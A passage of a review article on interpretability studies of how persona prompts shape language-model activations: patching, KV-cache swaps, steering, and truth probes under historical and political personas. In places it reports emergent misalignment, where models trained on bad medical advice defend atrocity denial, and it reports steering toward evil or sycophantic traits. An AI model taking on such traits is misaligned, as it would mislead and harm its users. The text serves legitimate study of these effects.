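$$\Delta_r = \bigl[l_{\text{correct}}(P) - l_{\text{correct}}(C)\bigr] - \bigl[\mu(P) - \mu(C)\bigr],$$

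where $l_{\text{correct}}$ is the score of the correct letter before the softmax, $\mu$ is the average score of the four letters, $P$ is the patched run and $C$ is the run before patching. Subtracting the averages removes any change that raises all four letters equally.

Over ten pairs of personas, the largest effects came from MLP layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11. Copying the first MLP layer's output at the persona word alone worked almost as well as copying it at every token. The early MLP layers had no direct effect on the answer, so their influence must pass through later layers. Some attention heads in the middle of the model attended more to the persona word when it named a race, and this attention fell when the researchers replaced the early MLP output with that from a "good student" run. Poonia and Jain conclude that early layers turn the persona word into a richer representation,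 which middle-layer attention carries to the answer.

Part of this pattern follows from the design. The two prompts in most pairs differ in one word, so any difference between the runs has to start there. The more informative finding is that the middle attention layers respond to the difference. The larger Llama 3.2 3B showed much the same pattern, but Qwen 2.5 1.5B also showed large effects in its first attention layer and its 18th MLP layer. Because each answer is a single letter, the experiment can't show whether a model keeps going back to the persona word during a long reply.

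### When persona and task add up

Xu's conclusion that no single vector can replace a persona text rests on comparing four prompts. Suppose that the persona is Yoda and the task is a haiku about Monday mornings. The other three prompts replace the persona with "a thoughtful person", the task with advice on a difficult decision, or both. Write $h_{XY}$ for the activation with the persona and the task, $h_{XB}$ with only the persona, $h_{BY}$ with only the task, and $h_{BB}$ with neither. Then

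$$\Delta_X = h_{XB} - h_{BB}, \qquad \Delta_Y = h_{BY} - h_{BB},$$

$$\text{Inter} = (h_{XY} - h_{BB}) - \Delta_X - \Delta_Y .$$

$\Delta_X$ is the persona effect, $\Delta_Y$ is the task effect, and the interaction is the difference between the combined effect and their sum. If the interaction were zero, the Yoda persona would shift the activation in the same way for a haiku as for advice.

Close to the start of the answer, the sum of the separate persona and task effects points in nearly the same direction as the actual combined change, though the two do interact. Xu combined eight detailed personas with six tasks in Gemma 2 2B. At the last token of the prompt, in layer 14, the sum had a median cosine of 0.82 with the actual combined change. The persona and task effects had a cosine of only 0.17 with each other, so the high figure can't be explained by the two pointing in similar directions.

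Xu then replaced the real activation at that token with the sum and let the run continue, with the persona text still in the prompt. To measure the damage, he compared the probabilities of the next ten tokens using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_w p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)},$$

where $p$ comes from the normal run and $q$ from the altered one. It is zero when the two agree exactly, and Xu treats values below about 0.1 as essentially no change. The median was 0.07 at layer 10, 0.23 at layer 14 and 0.52 at layer 18.

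A low divergence could mean that the sum is a good approximation, or that this activation matters little because later layers and later tokens can attend to the persona text again. A second test suggests that the second explanation accounts for much of the result. Xu checked 24 replies of 80 tokens for phrases typical of the persona, such as "single point of failure" for a software engineer. At least one such phrase appeared in 16 of the 24 normal replies and in 14 with the sum in place. When Xu subtracted the persona effect at the last token of the prompt, 15 replies still contained one, compared with only one reply when the prompt had no persona text, so the replies were evidently getting the persona from somewhere other than that token.

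The opposite test supports the same conclusion. Xu ran each task with the prompt "As a thoughtful person", which gave a median divergence of 3.05 from the reply with the full persona. Inserting the sum at layer 14 reduced this by only about 7%, to 2.84. Even inserting the true activation, copied from the run with the persona, reduced it by only about 13%, to 2.64. Inserting the sum at several layers at once gave medians between 2.81 and 3.04.

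This is good evidence against a character state held entirely in the last token before the reply. If the model condensed the whole persona into that token and later words drew on it, inserting the true activation should have recovered far more. The experiment doesn't exclude a state spread over several tokens. In "As X, do Y", every word of the task comes after the persona and could hold information about it. Xu altered only the last of these tokens and inserted the true activation at only one layer, so information carried through the whole task description would have survived both tests.

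### Swapping the stored keys and values

A more thorough intervention replaces the key-value cache. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this in Llama 3.1 8B with two personas. Nurse Reyes is a terse, deadpan emergency-room veteran, and Priya is an anxious, apologetic coding-bootcamp graduate. Both answered a user whose sourdough starter had died. The researchers first recorded the cache while the model replied as Priya. They then ran the model with the nurse's prompt and, after each new token, overwrote some layers of its cache with Priya's entries.

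The table shows averages over ten replies per condition. The second column counts phrases typical of Priya, such as "um" and "oh no". Lexical variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, so it falls when a reply repeats words. The last column gives the position of the layer-28 activation, which is positive when the activation is closer to Priya's average than to the nurse's.

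| Layers replaced | Priya phrases per 100 words | Lexical variety | Layer-28 position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.3 | 0.85 | −1.38 |
| 9–20 | 15.5 | 0.77 | +3.83 |
| 21–31 | 10.5 | 0.39 | +4.09 |
| All | 24.8 | 0.65 | +3.96 |

Replacing layers 9 to 20 made the nurse's run sound like Priya with little repetition. Replacing the late layers or the entire cache also brought in Priya's phrases, but the replies became repetitive ("three months, three months, three months"). Replacing the early layers did not change the nurse's voice.

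Sun and colleagues describe the early-layer result as a dissociation between representation and behaviour, because the values in layers 1 to 8 matched Priya's closely but the text did not change. That match follows from the method, since the replacement values were Priya's. At layer 28, the activation stayed on the nurse's side, so the representation and the behaviour agreed there. The other three rows make a better case for a dissociation. Their layer-28 positions are almost the same but their text is very different, so someone who looked only at that position could not tell whether Priya's text was fluent or broken.

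The location fits the earlier finding by Izawa and colleagues that the attention heads carrying personality traits are at around layer 14 of the same model. Within the middle band, replacing the cache only in layers 9 to 12 produced almost no Priya phrases (0.5 per 100 words), while replacing it in layers 13 to 16 produced 5.6 and in layers 17 to 20 produced 6.2. Mixing the two caches half and half in layers 9 to 20 produced 3.2, about a fifth of the full effect.

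Priya's cache also contains the words of her reply, so the swap could have worked by importing her wording. To test this, the researchers ran both prompts with the same reply and copied the keys and values from Priya's run into the nurse's. The layer-28 activation still moved to Priya's side when they replaced the keys and values in the middle layers (+3.60), the late layers (+2.42) or all layers (+2.83), but not when they replaced those in the early layers (−1.09). The cache therefore contains information about the persona beyond the words of the reply.

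This result rules out wording as the only route, but it doesn't decide between direct reading and relay, because Sun and colleagues didn't compare replacing the cache entries of the persona description with replacing those of the reply. In a longer check with three replies of 150 tokens, Priya's phrases fell from 16.7 to 11.9 per 100 words, about the same decline as in unaltered replies with her prompt (17.5 to 11.7). The persona therefore didn't fade unusually fast while the cache kept supplying it. But Sun and colleagues repeated the replacement at every step, so the test doesn't show whether the persona would last without renewal.

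The study is also very small, with one model, one pair of personas, one question and ten samples per condition, mostly of 50 tokens. Sun and colleagues chose the pair because its layer-28 averages are unusually far apart, 7.2 units against about 3 for a typical pair. Many of Priya's typical phrases are hesitations and apologies, so a reply that is becoming incoherent can score as more like her. The researchers therefore treat the phrase counts as a rough indicator and don't claim to have shown control of the persona's behaviour.

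### Why a push at one layer seems to vanish

Before turning to the cache, Sun and colleagues tried to change the persona by altering activations at a single layer. At each token, they measured how far the layer-28 activation was from Priya's average and added a vector to move it towards that average. By the next token, the activation had mostly returned to where it started. Across three settings with five runs each, the average ratio of the size of this return to the size of the push was between 0.98 and 1.00, and the return was in nearly the opposite direction to the push (average cosines of −0.90 to −0.93). They call this "reset dynamics" and describe it as a restoring force in the model.

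It is tempting to read this as proof that the model has no lasting persona state, or that it defends the one it has. The architecture offers a simpler explanation. Let $a$ be the activation at one token before the push $f$, and let $b$ be the activation at the next token before its own push. The measured return is

$$b - (a + f) = (b - a) - f .$$

A push applied after layer 28 affects only the layers above it, so it can change layer 28 at the next token only by changing which word the model writes. $b$ will therefore be about what it would have been without the push. If $f$ is large compared with the ordinary difference between neighbouring tokens, the return is roughly $-f$, whatever the model represents. The five runs with a much weaker push behaved as this predicts. The ordinary differences were no longer negligible in those runs, and the ratio was 1.64 with a cosine of only −0.40.

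Such pushes can still affect the text despite the cancellation. In a pilot experiment, Sun and colleagues added a fixed vector at layer 28 at every token. At moderate strength, the model given the nurse's prompt wrote fluent text in the voice of each of three other personas, though the researchers took only one sample for each setting. The push did not have to accumulate, because they renewed it at each token. Each pushed token could also still influence later ones through the words chosen and the keys and values above layer 28.

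### Drift over a conversation

If a model held a persona as a lasting state, one might expect the persona to carry over from turn to turn. Lu and colleagues tracked three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters during conversations of up to 15 turns. They measured each model's position along the Assistant Axis, a direction in its activations that runs from the characters it can play to the default Assistant. Other language models played the users, and the tested models had no system prompt. Each model stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code or writing, but drifted away when the user worked through emotional problems or pressed it about the nature of AI.

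The researchers then used a separate small model to turn each of about 15,000 user messages into a vector representing its meaning, and fitted a regression to predict the next reply's position on the axis from these vectors. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the position had changed since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that the position depends mostly on the most recent message and not on the previous position, though they note that the message itself depends on the conversation so far.

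Lu and colleagues found that the latest message predicts the model's position along the axis better than it predicts the change in position. This counts against one form of persistence, in which each message pushes the model some distance along the axis and the pushes accumulate. In that case, the latest message would determine the latest push, so it should predict the change better than the position.

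Beyond that, the two figures are less informative than they look. Consider a model with no carry-over at all, whose position is the sum of a part $g$ that the latest message determines and some random variation. Let $g$ account for 65% of the variance, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between $g$ in successive turns. The change between turns then has a predictable part of $(1-\rho)g$, and the message explains the share

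$$R^2_{\text{change}} = \frac{0.65\,(1-\rho)^2}{2 \times 0.65\,(1-\rho) + 2 \times 0.35} .$$

This is 0.33 with unrelated messages ($\rho = 0$) and 0.10 with $\rho = 0.55$, which seems plausible for a user who stays on one topic. So a model without any persistence could produce the reported numbers.

A highly persistent model could also produce a similar result. If each conversation settled early at its own level and stayed near it, a message about a user's grief would predict the position well, because it would show which kind of conversation it came from. It would predict almost nothing about the change, because the variation from turn to turn would be random. Lu and colleagues' messages came from four very different kinds of conversation, so some of the high $R^2$ for position may come from recognising the topic.

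Researchers could separate these cases by giving a model the same user message after different histories, or by checking whether the previous position improves the prediction once the message is known. Even a clear effect of history would not show which of the three routes produced it, because the model can still read every earlier turn in its context. The conversations also had no system prompt, so they show how stable the default Assistant is rather than how long a persona prompt's effect lasts.

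### What prompting does that ordinary steering doesn't

Steering renews its effect by adding a vector at every token. If adding the same vector each time reproduced everything a prompt does, the prompt could be acting only as a fixed bias on each token. To compare steering and prompting directly, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, generated a reply with a trait instruction in the prompt, then had the model read the same reply without the instruction. The difference between the two activations at each token is what the instruction contributes beyond the wording of the reply.

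That difference was very uneven. When Llama 3.2 3B was instructed to be sycophantic, the prompt moved the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. The strong effects tended to occur at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could become more or less sycophantic. Other traits and models gave similar results. This doesn't look like a constant bias or a character state equally active at every word.

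Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how much of the change arises at each layer. At a single layer, they replaced the activations of the instruction's tokens with those from a run without the instruction, then recorded the effect on later tokens. In each of three models, some layers showed almost no effect beyond the first few tokens of the user's question, but the effect was much more widespread in the layers between them. This is the most direct evidence here that tokens well after the instruction still read its keys and values. However, the experiment measured the size of changes in activations, and doesn't show how much of the trait would remain in the text if those tokens could no longer read the instruction.

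The researchers then built a steering method that imitates the uneven pattern:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,z, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; h \cdot w + b) .$$

Here $z$ is a steering vector, $\alpha$ sets the overall strength, and $\lambda$ estimates how strongly the prompt would have acted at this token, based on the current activation. Training adjusts $z$, $w$ and $b$ so that the steered activations match the prompted ones. The method runs without the instruction and applies the same rule to each token.

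The test covered three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. In Llama 3.1 8B, prompting scored 95.7 out of 100 for expressing the trait. At the same level of coherence, an ordinary constant vector at one layer scored 30.2, while the token-specific version scored 74.7 at one layer and 96.4 at all layers. Constant vectors trained to match the prompted activations at all layers scored 91.3, and in Llama 3.2 3B they slightly outperformed the token-specific ones. Much of the gap between steering and prompting therefore seems to come from the choice of vector and from steering at only one layer.

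The model can also partly correct a crude intervention. Immediately after constant steering at one layer, the activations were further from the prompted ones than unsteered activations were, but a few layers later they were closer. Prompts and simple steering vectors can therefore produce similar activations in late layers in different ways, so a match there is weak evidence that they work the same way.

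Imitation worked less well for instructions about format, such as "include two sections". In Gemma 2 9B, prompting achieved 85.7% accuracy and the best imitation 71.9%, though the two were close in three smaller models. Some of these instructions contain a number, which a single direction can't specify. For many others, one direction per layer was too simple to reproduce the prompted activations. A simple trait may therefore be little more than a rule that the model reapplies at every token, but a persona with a name, a history and opinions probably needs more.

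In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave three language models and three vision-language models the same texts or images under two different prompts, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" They recorded the activation at the last token of the input, then looked for one mathematical rule that would turn every activation under the first prompt into its counterpart under the second.

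They tried increasingly flexible rules. The simplest is a translation, $x \mapsto x + b$, which adds the same vector to every text and is what ordinary steering does. The next ones also allow rotation with uniform scaling, and then separate scaling along each rotated axis. An affine map, $x \mapsto b + (x - a)M$, can also mix dimensions through the matrix $M$. A small neural network supplied the most flexible rule. They scored each one by how much of the squared difference between the two sets of activations it removed on new texts or images:

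$$R^2_k = \frac{\text{RSS}_0 - \text{RSS}_k}{\text{RSS}_0},$$

where $\text{RSS}_0$ is the squared difference without any rule and $\text{RSS}_k$ is what remains after applying rule $k$.

Translation explained the largest share. But a translation moves all the points together, so the distances between them stay the same. If the first prompt groups stories by topic, a translation can't regroup them by emotion. The affine map was the first rule that nearly recovered the arrangement under the second prompt, and the neural network did only slightly better. When the researchers inserted the transformed activations into runs with the first prompt, translation alone made the models answer the second question more often, and the more flexible rules brought the answers closer to those under the second prompt.

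Likewise, a safety prompt that only shifted all activations by the same amount could lower the threshold for refusing, but it could not move harmful and harmless requests further apart. Cheng and Kriegeskorte did not test safety or persona prompts, so it is unclear whether these only shift the activations or also reorganise them. They also took their measurements at the last input token, where activations in the upper layers largely reflect the coming answer. Some of the regrouping by emotion may therefore show that the model is about to write "joy" or "sadness" rather than that it has reorganised its representation of the story.

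### The same words with different activations

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the model's activations had almost the same layer-28 position for very different text. Activations can also differ when the text is the same. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models to think about an unrelated word while writing a particular sentence, then measured how closely the activations at the sentence's tokens aligned with a vector for that word.

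When asked to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, Claude Opus 4.1 represented the word "aquariums" in certain layers. When told *not* to think about aquariums, it represented the word less strongly, but still more than without any instruction. Offering a reward for thinking about a word had similar effects to asking directly. The basic result held in every Claude model Lindsey tested, and the more recent ones showed some signs of separating "thinking" about a word more clearly from writing it.

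These closed models are probably much larger than the ones in the other experiments, so the finding may not apply to models of a few billion parameters. It does show that an instruction can change what a model represents during a reply without showing up in the words. The sentence contained nothing about aquariums, so the information must have come from the instruction through the stored keys and values. Lindsey did not test whether each token read the instruction itself or picked up the concept from the tokens before it.

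## Does playing a character change what the model represents as true or good?

An instruction can change a model's activations without changing its text. The role-play view predicts that a persona changes what the model says but not what it represents as true. For example, a model told to be Charles Darwin in 1882 will say that light travels through a luminiferous aether, which physicists long ago stopped believing in, but it should still encode the claim as false.

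Two 2026 studies used activations to test whether playing a character changes what a model represents as true or good, and their conclusions seem opposed. Sturgeon and colleagues gave models historical personas and concluded that prompting changes a model's output but hardly changes what it represents as true. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) gave models political personas and found that a one-sentence prompt changed the relations between concepts such as "liberal" and "good". Truth probes then gave different readings of the same claim under different personas.

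### Historical personas and outdated beliefs

Sturgeon and colleagues used personas from the past because the mistaken beliefs of such people are fairly well known, while it is hard to say exactly what most fictional characters should believe. The 15 personas were ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five general types, such as a Renaissance adviser. The main model was Llama 3.3 70B, with Qwen 3 8B as a check.

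For each persona, a language model wrote 120 statements of each of several kinds. The most important comparison is between falsehoods the persona would have believed and falsehoods the persona would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that the aether transmits light but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. If a persona prompt makes the model represent the first kind as more true relative to the second, general confusion about what is true can't easily explain the change.

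The truth probe was a logistic classifier trained, with no persona, on 800 true and 800 false statements. The researchers put each test statement in the user's turn and read the activation at the statement's last token, before the markers that precede a reply.

The prompts led Llama to adopt a character's biographical details more fully than the character's outlook. When asked about facts such as its name, birthplace and era, Llama answered as the character 100% of the time. On open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, a judge gave its answers an average of 59 out of 100 for being in character. The same model scored 87 when fine-tuned on a character's answers.

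### What the protection gap measures

The probe's score for a statement, $s$, is in log-odds, so zero means a 50% probability of "true". Every kind of statement scored lower with a persona prompt than without one. The table gives the average changes over the 15 personas at layer 30 of 80, with an example for Darwin.

| Kind of statement | Example | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact, true in any era | The Sun is larger than the Moon | −2.38 |
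| False, and the character would reject it | The Sun orbits the Earth | −1.88 |
| True, and the character would accept it | Species evolve by natural selection | −1.61 |
| False, and the character would accept it | The aether transmits light | −0.91 |

Sturgeon and colleagues call the difference between the two kinds of falsehood the protection gap:

$$\text{gap} = \Delta s_{\text{accepted}} - \Delta s_{\text{rejected}} .$$

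Here the difference is $-0.91 - (-1.88) = 0.97$. At layer 56, the layer used for the main comparison, it is 0.86 and is positive for all 15 personas. "Protected" therefore means only that the character's false beliefs fell less than other falsehoods did.

A gap of 0.86 in log-odds multiplies the odds of "true" by about 2.4. The resulting change in probability depends on the starting point, since 50% would rise to 70% but 0.1% only to 0.24%.

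Sturgeon and colleagues don't count this as belief, partly because the character's false beliefs stayed on the false side of the probe's boundary. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because simple truths scored around +2.0 without a persona. If that figure is typical, a fall of 2.38 would put them on the false side too. The persona prompt seems to move the probe's zero point, so only comparisons between kinds of statement are very informative. The researchers also say that chat formatting shifts the absolute scores.

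Other results are better evidence. With or without the prompt, the model showed only a small, statistically insignificant difference between truths Darwin would have accepted and truths he would have rejected, such as continental drift. If it had adopted Darwin's view of the world, it should have represented the rejected truths as less true. The size of the gap also doesn't match behaviour, since it was larger for prompting (0.86) than for an intensive form of character training (0.56), even though the trained models defended their false beliefs far more stubbornly.

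Part of the gap may not depend on a persona. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced the system prompt with 32 questions and answers about the character's life, which produced a gap of 0.88 in Llama. The gap was still 0.33 to 0.36 with 32 encyclopedia facts unrelated to the character, and 0.67 with facts about other historical people. Qwen showed a gap only with facts about the character. The researchers did not run these controls for the system prompts.

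The model does seem to encode what people of an era believed, but separately from what is true. A second probe, trained to distinguish falsehoods a character would accept from those he would reject, was right 95.2% of the time, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's. This is what one would expect on the character view, since an author has to keep track of both what is true and what the character believes. However, the probe may have relied partly on wording, because many of the rejected falsehoods were fabrications, while the accepted ones were real historical theories.

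### Prompting compared with three kinds of training

To judge whether the shift is small, Sturgeon and colleagues compared it with what training can do. They used three methods.

- **Persona fine-tuning** trained the model on 300 questions answered in character.
- **Character training** started from a short written description of the character's voice and outlook. The model learned to prefer answers based on it to its own ordinary ones, and then trained on descriptions of itself written as the character.
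- **Emergent misalignment** is the broad bad behaviour that can follow from training on narrow harmful material, in this case bad medical advice. Llama gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions afterwards.

Scores from different models aren't directly comparable, so the researchers rescaled them. If $\bar{s}_F$ and $\bar{s}_T$ are the average scores of ordinary false and true statements, the calibrated score is

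$$z = \frac{s - \bar{s}_F}{\bar{s}_T - \bar{s}_F},$$

which is 0 for a typical falsehood and 1 for a typical truth. The lift is the change in $z$ for the false statements of interest. The researchers also tested whether models would stick to these statements. They put the claim into the conversation as something the model had already said, then either challenged it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or asked a question whose answer depended on it. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

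| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The figures in the first column aren't quite comparable, because the one for emergent misalignment comes from different statements, which deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible for them.

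Sturgeon and colleagues chart the lift from persona prompts but give no number. We can roughly estimate the calibrated gap from their results for character training at layer 56, where the gap is +0.56 in raw units and +0.04 on the calibrated scale with the original model's probe. One calibrated unit is therefore about 14 raw units, so the prompt's raw gap of +0.86 is about +0.06 on the calibrated scale. For Qwen, they report a calibrated gap of +0.033 for prompting, which was positive for only 9 of the 15 personas, compared with +0.089 for persona fine-tuning and +0.050 for character training.

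The estimate for Llama depends heavily on which truths and falsehoods set the scale. When the researchers took them from the character-trained model instead of the original one, keeping the probe's direction the same, the gap rose from +0.04 to +0.39. Nobody has published the same check for prompts. A persona prompt lowers the scores of simple truths by 2.38 and those of obvious falsehoods by 1.99, so it probably shortens the scale a little, and +0.06 may be too low.

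Sturgeon and colleagues accept that the probe may track coherence or likelihood as well as truth. Llama's score for the characters' false beliefs was 0.43 after persona fine-tuning, which had raised it by 0.05, so it must have been about 0.38 before. Old scientific errors therefore scored more than a third of the way from false to true even when the model was playing no character, perhaps because they sound plausible.

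The challenge test has a similar problem. When a user questioned the model fine-tuned as Darwin about the aether, it backed down in character, with "I confess I am no physicist". The researchers take such replies as a sign of weak commitment, but their prompt describes Darwin as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, so the character would back down too. This objection applies less to the question about consequences, where the fine-tuned models still used the false belief only about a third of the time.

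The models with emergent misalignment tended to defend nearly every kind of false claim when challenged, including simple factual errors unrelated to their training. A general refusal to back down doesn't fully explain this, because Llama defended misaligned falsehoods 55% of the time but ordinary truths only 35%. The probe results were more specific, with a lift of +0.29 for atrocity denial and +0.01 for unrelated factual errors.

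The amount of training doesn't explain the difference between role-play and emergent misalignment. Two models were each trained on 7,049 examples. The one trained to be the mathematician Ada Lovelace reached a lift of +0.17 and defended its claims 3.3% of the time, while the one trained on bad medical advice reached +0.44 and defended its claims 45.8% of the time. Still, a lift of +0.17 isn't negligible, so enough training on a character's answers can shift what a large model represents as true.

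### How political personas rearrange concepts

Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether concepts keep the same relations to each other when the model takes on a perspective, rather than whether the model rates a claim as true. Their prompts were "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" and the equivalent for a conservative Republican. For comparison, they used an empty system prompt and an instruction to respond as a helpful AI assistant. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 8B and repeated the analyses on seven other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

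The researchers put 9,493 common words into five short templates, such as a question about what the word means to the model. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, about three quarters of the way up the layers, and averaged over the templates to get one vector per word. They also built 33 axes for contrasts such as good–bad, soft–hard and liberal–conservative, each from ten pairs of opposite words. They computed the word vectors and axes separately for each persona.

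Without a system prompt, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was almost uncorrelated with its position on the good–bad axis ($r = .02$). The helpful-assistant prompt produced a weak correlation ($r = .21$). Under the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" ($r = .75$), whereas under the conservative persona, words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" ($r = .79$). The axes themselves shifted in the same way, with a cosine between "liberal" and "good" of .39 under the liberal persona and −.47 under the conservative one.

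Each persona's preference for its own party is unsurprising. The smaller changes are more interesting because the prompts don't mention them. Under the liberal persona, "collective" had a cosine similarity of .35 with "strong" and .29 with "good", while under the conservative persona it was almost unrelated to either. The conservative persona linked "hard" with "good" (.29), which the liberal persona did not.

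These changes were similar across models, with the patterns of differences in any two models correlating at .84 on average. They also resembled differences in real political writing. Kozlowski and colleagues trained word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector based on the words around it, on 69 million tokens each of liberal and conservative text. The liberal–conservative differences in those vectors correlated with the models' persona differences at $r = .64$ on average. The researchers chose the word2vec settings after trying several, so the true agreement may be somewhat lower.

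To test whether the new arrangement affects behaviour, they steered the model along one axis while it made a judgement on another. For example, they pushed the activation towards "feminine" while the model decided whether a word went more with "good" or "bad". If the two axes point in similar directions under a persona, the push should also shift the judgement. They tested 1,056 combinations of axes on 1,000 words each.

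| Axis relations used to predict the spillover | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| The persona's own | .59 | .74 |
| The helpful assistant's | .54 | .64 |
| The opposite persona's | .44 | .57 |

A persona's own arrangement of concepts predicted the effects best, but the opposite persona's arrangement also predicted them fairly well. This suggests that personas share most of the structure and each adjusts it. The adjustments matter for behaviour, since differences between the two personas' arrangements predicted the differences in spillover at $r = .69$. The researchers steered at the token from which the model produces its answer, so this test shows how the persona shapes judgements as the model makes them, but it doesn't show that the persona changed how the model encoded the word when it first read it.

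### The same claim under two personas

Kozlowski and colleagues then trained probes for truth and moral acceptability on uncontroversial examples, without any system prompt. The true and false statements came from Wikipedia articles, with one detail changed to make the false ones. The moral examples described pairs of actions, such as calling in sick honestly or lying about being sick. The researchers used ordinary linear probes, probes built on sparse-autoencoder features, and probes built from the vectors of words like "correct" and "false".

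Without a prompt, the truth probes were 94% to 99% accurate on new examples of the same uncontroversial kind, and the morality probes were about 99% accurate. Both kinds of probe stayed accurate under the political personas, except that the sparse-autoencoder truth probe fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

The results for contested claims were very different. The researchers used 360 statements on subjects such as election fraud, climate change and COVID-19, half likely to appeal to liberals and half to conservatives. For the liberal statements, the linear probe's median probability of "true" was 86% without a prompt and 98% under the liberal persona. Under the conservative persona, the median was well below 50% for all three kinds of probe. Moral judgements shifted even more. For conservative positions on subjects such as abortion, gun ownership and unions, the median probability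 of "acceptable" was 3% to 21% under the liberal persona, depending on the probe, and 67% to 97% under the conservative one.

Even under the conservative persona, the probes rated many conservative factual claims as untrue, so they weren't simply following the party label. The model itself also rarely denied climate change in that role. The other seven models showed the same general pattern, although one probe in the smallest, Gemma 3 4B, moved significantly in the wrong direction on conservative claims.

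### Why the studies may disagree

The two studies used different claims, read different tokens and reported different units. Each difference could account for part of the disagreement, but no one has varied them one at a time, so the explanations below are inferences.

Subject matter is the most obvious candidate explanation. Almost everything written about the aether since physicists abandoned it treats it as a mistake, so the training text gives a persona little to draw on. On abortion or unions, the training text includes millions of people on both sides. Kozlowski and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because uncontroversial statements kept their readings and the model resisted climate denial even in the conservative role. However, the distinction can't just be between facts and opinions, because one of their examples, "Massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election", is a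 factual claim that the evidence contradicts. The effect may depend on whether many writers in the training data sincerely assert the claim. The uncontroversial statements are also a weak test of resistance, since no political persona has any reason to dispute who directed *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

The units also exaggerate the contrast. Kozlowski and colleagues report probabilities, and contested claims tend to start in the range where a given change in log-odds shifts the probability more. In log-odds, the rise from 86% to 98% is about 2.1, and a fall from 86% to 50% is about 1.8. Both are still more than twice the protection gap of 0.86, if scores from different probes are comparable at all. So the political effect does look larger, but by less than the phrases "well below 50%" and "little representational change" suggest.

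The choice of token may matter most. Sturgeon and colleagues read the end of the statement, while Kozlowski and colleagues read the last token before the reply, where they say persona effects are largest. Truth could well behave as harmfulness and refusal do, with the model representing whether the claim is true mostly at the end of the statement and its coming answer at the last token before the reply. Joshi et al. (2024) had already shown that a probe can tell whether a model's answer will be truthful before the model generates it.

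A probe trained without a persona can't separate the two. In its training data, the model is about to affirm the true statements and deny the false ones, so truth and the coming answer always agree. Suppose the activation has one coordinate for truth, $t$, equal to 1 or −1, and another for the coming answer, $a$, equal to $k$ or $-k$. A logistic probe that penalises large weights will use both in proportion to their size, which gives

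$$s = c\,(t + k a)$$

for some positive $c$. Now let a persona make the model affirm a claim that it still encodes as false, so that $t = -1$ and $a = k$. The score is $c(k^2 - 1)$, compared with $c(k^2 + 1)$ for an ordinary truth. If the answer signal is strong, with $k = 3$, these are $8c$ and $10c$, and the claim reads as nearly as true as a real fact. If it is weak, with $k = \tfrac{1}{3}$, the score is about $-0.89c$, and the claim reads as false. A persona that never touched $t$ could therefore produce both studies' results, with a strong answer signal just before the reply and a weak one at the end of the statement.

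This doesn't prove that the political personas didn't change what the model represents as true. If $t$ had changed, the readings at the last token would look much the same. The close match between the probes and the model's behaviour, including its tendency not to deny climate change, fits either explanation.

Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether their result depended on reading a single token by rebuilding their axes from activations averaged over all the tokens after the system prompt. The pattern of differences between the two personas was almost identical ($r = .95$), so the effect is not an accident of reading one token, but the average size of a difference fell from .099 to .048. Because the average includes the last token, the whole prompt may carry a weaker version of the effect, or a strong effect in the last few tokens may be diluted. The check covered only the axes, not the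 truth probes. Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they placed their statements in the model's own turn instead of the user's, but they still read activations at the end of the statement.

The truth probe's accuracy on uncontroversial statements suggests that it still mostly measures truth after a persona has rearranged the activation space around it. But Kozlowski and colleagues rebuilt the 33 axes for each persona and kept the truth and morality probes fixed, so their results don't show whether a truth probe trained under the conservative prompt would point in the same direction. Sturgeon and colleagues did retrain their probe after fine-tuning. The new direction was almost the same as the old one for personas (cosine 0.97), but much less similar for emergent misalignment in Llama (0.58). In that Llama case, the original probe still detected the shift on atrocity denial, and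 gave a larger figure (+0.48) than the retrained one (+0.29).

Research on planted facts gives another reason for caution about the political results. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes giving models false facts, either in the prompt or through training on invented documents that treated them as true. Both methods made standard truth probes classify the false facts as true. The researchers then added some planted facts, labelled by whether they were actually true, to the probes' training data. The retrained probes still classified as true only the most plausible of the facts introduced through training. So a prompt can change how a standard probe classifies a claim without making a probe trained on planted facts classify it as true. The political results come from standard probes, and a similar correction might shrink them.

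The evidence favours the role-play view for facts that hardly anyone now disputes. For contested claims, the probe readings change with the character, which is consistent with the character view, but they could also change because the model is about to give a different answer. Moral judgements are even harder to interpret, because people don't agree on the correct answers about abortion or gun ownership that would be needed to test a probe.

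### Characters without their values

Whether a model adopts a character's name is a poor guide to whether it adopts the character's values. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built Personascope, a set of behavioural tests that scores the two separately, each from 0 to 1. Persona-adoption depth measures whether the model identifies as the character and keeps doing so under pressure, for example when a user asks it to step out of any role. Value drift measures how far the persona changes the model's answers to requests for harmful help and to moral questions. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, mainly with the personas of Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie.

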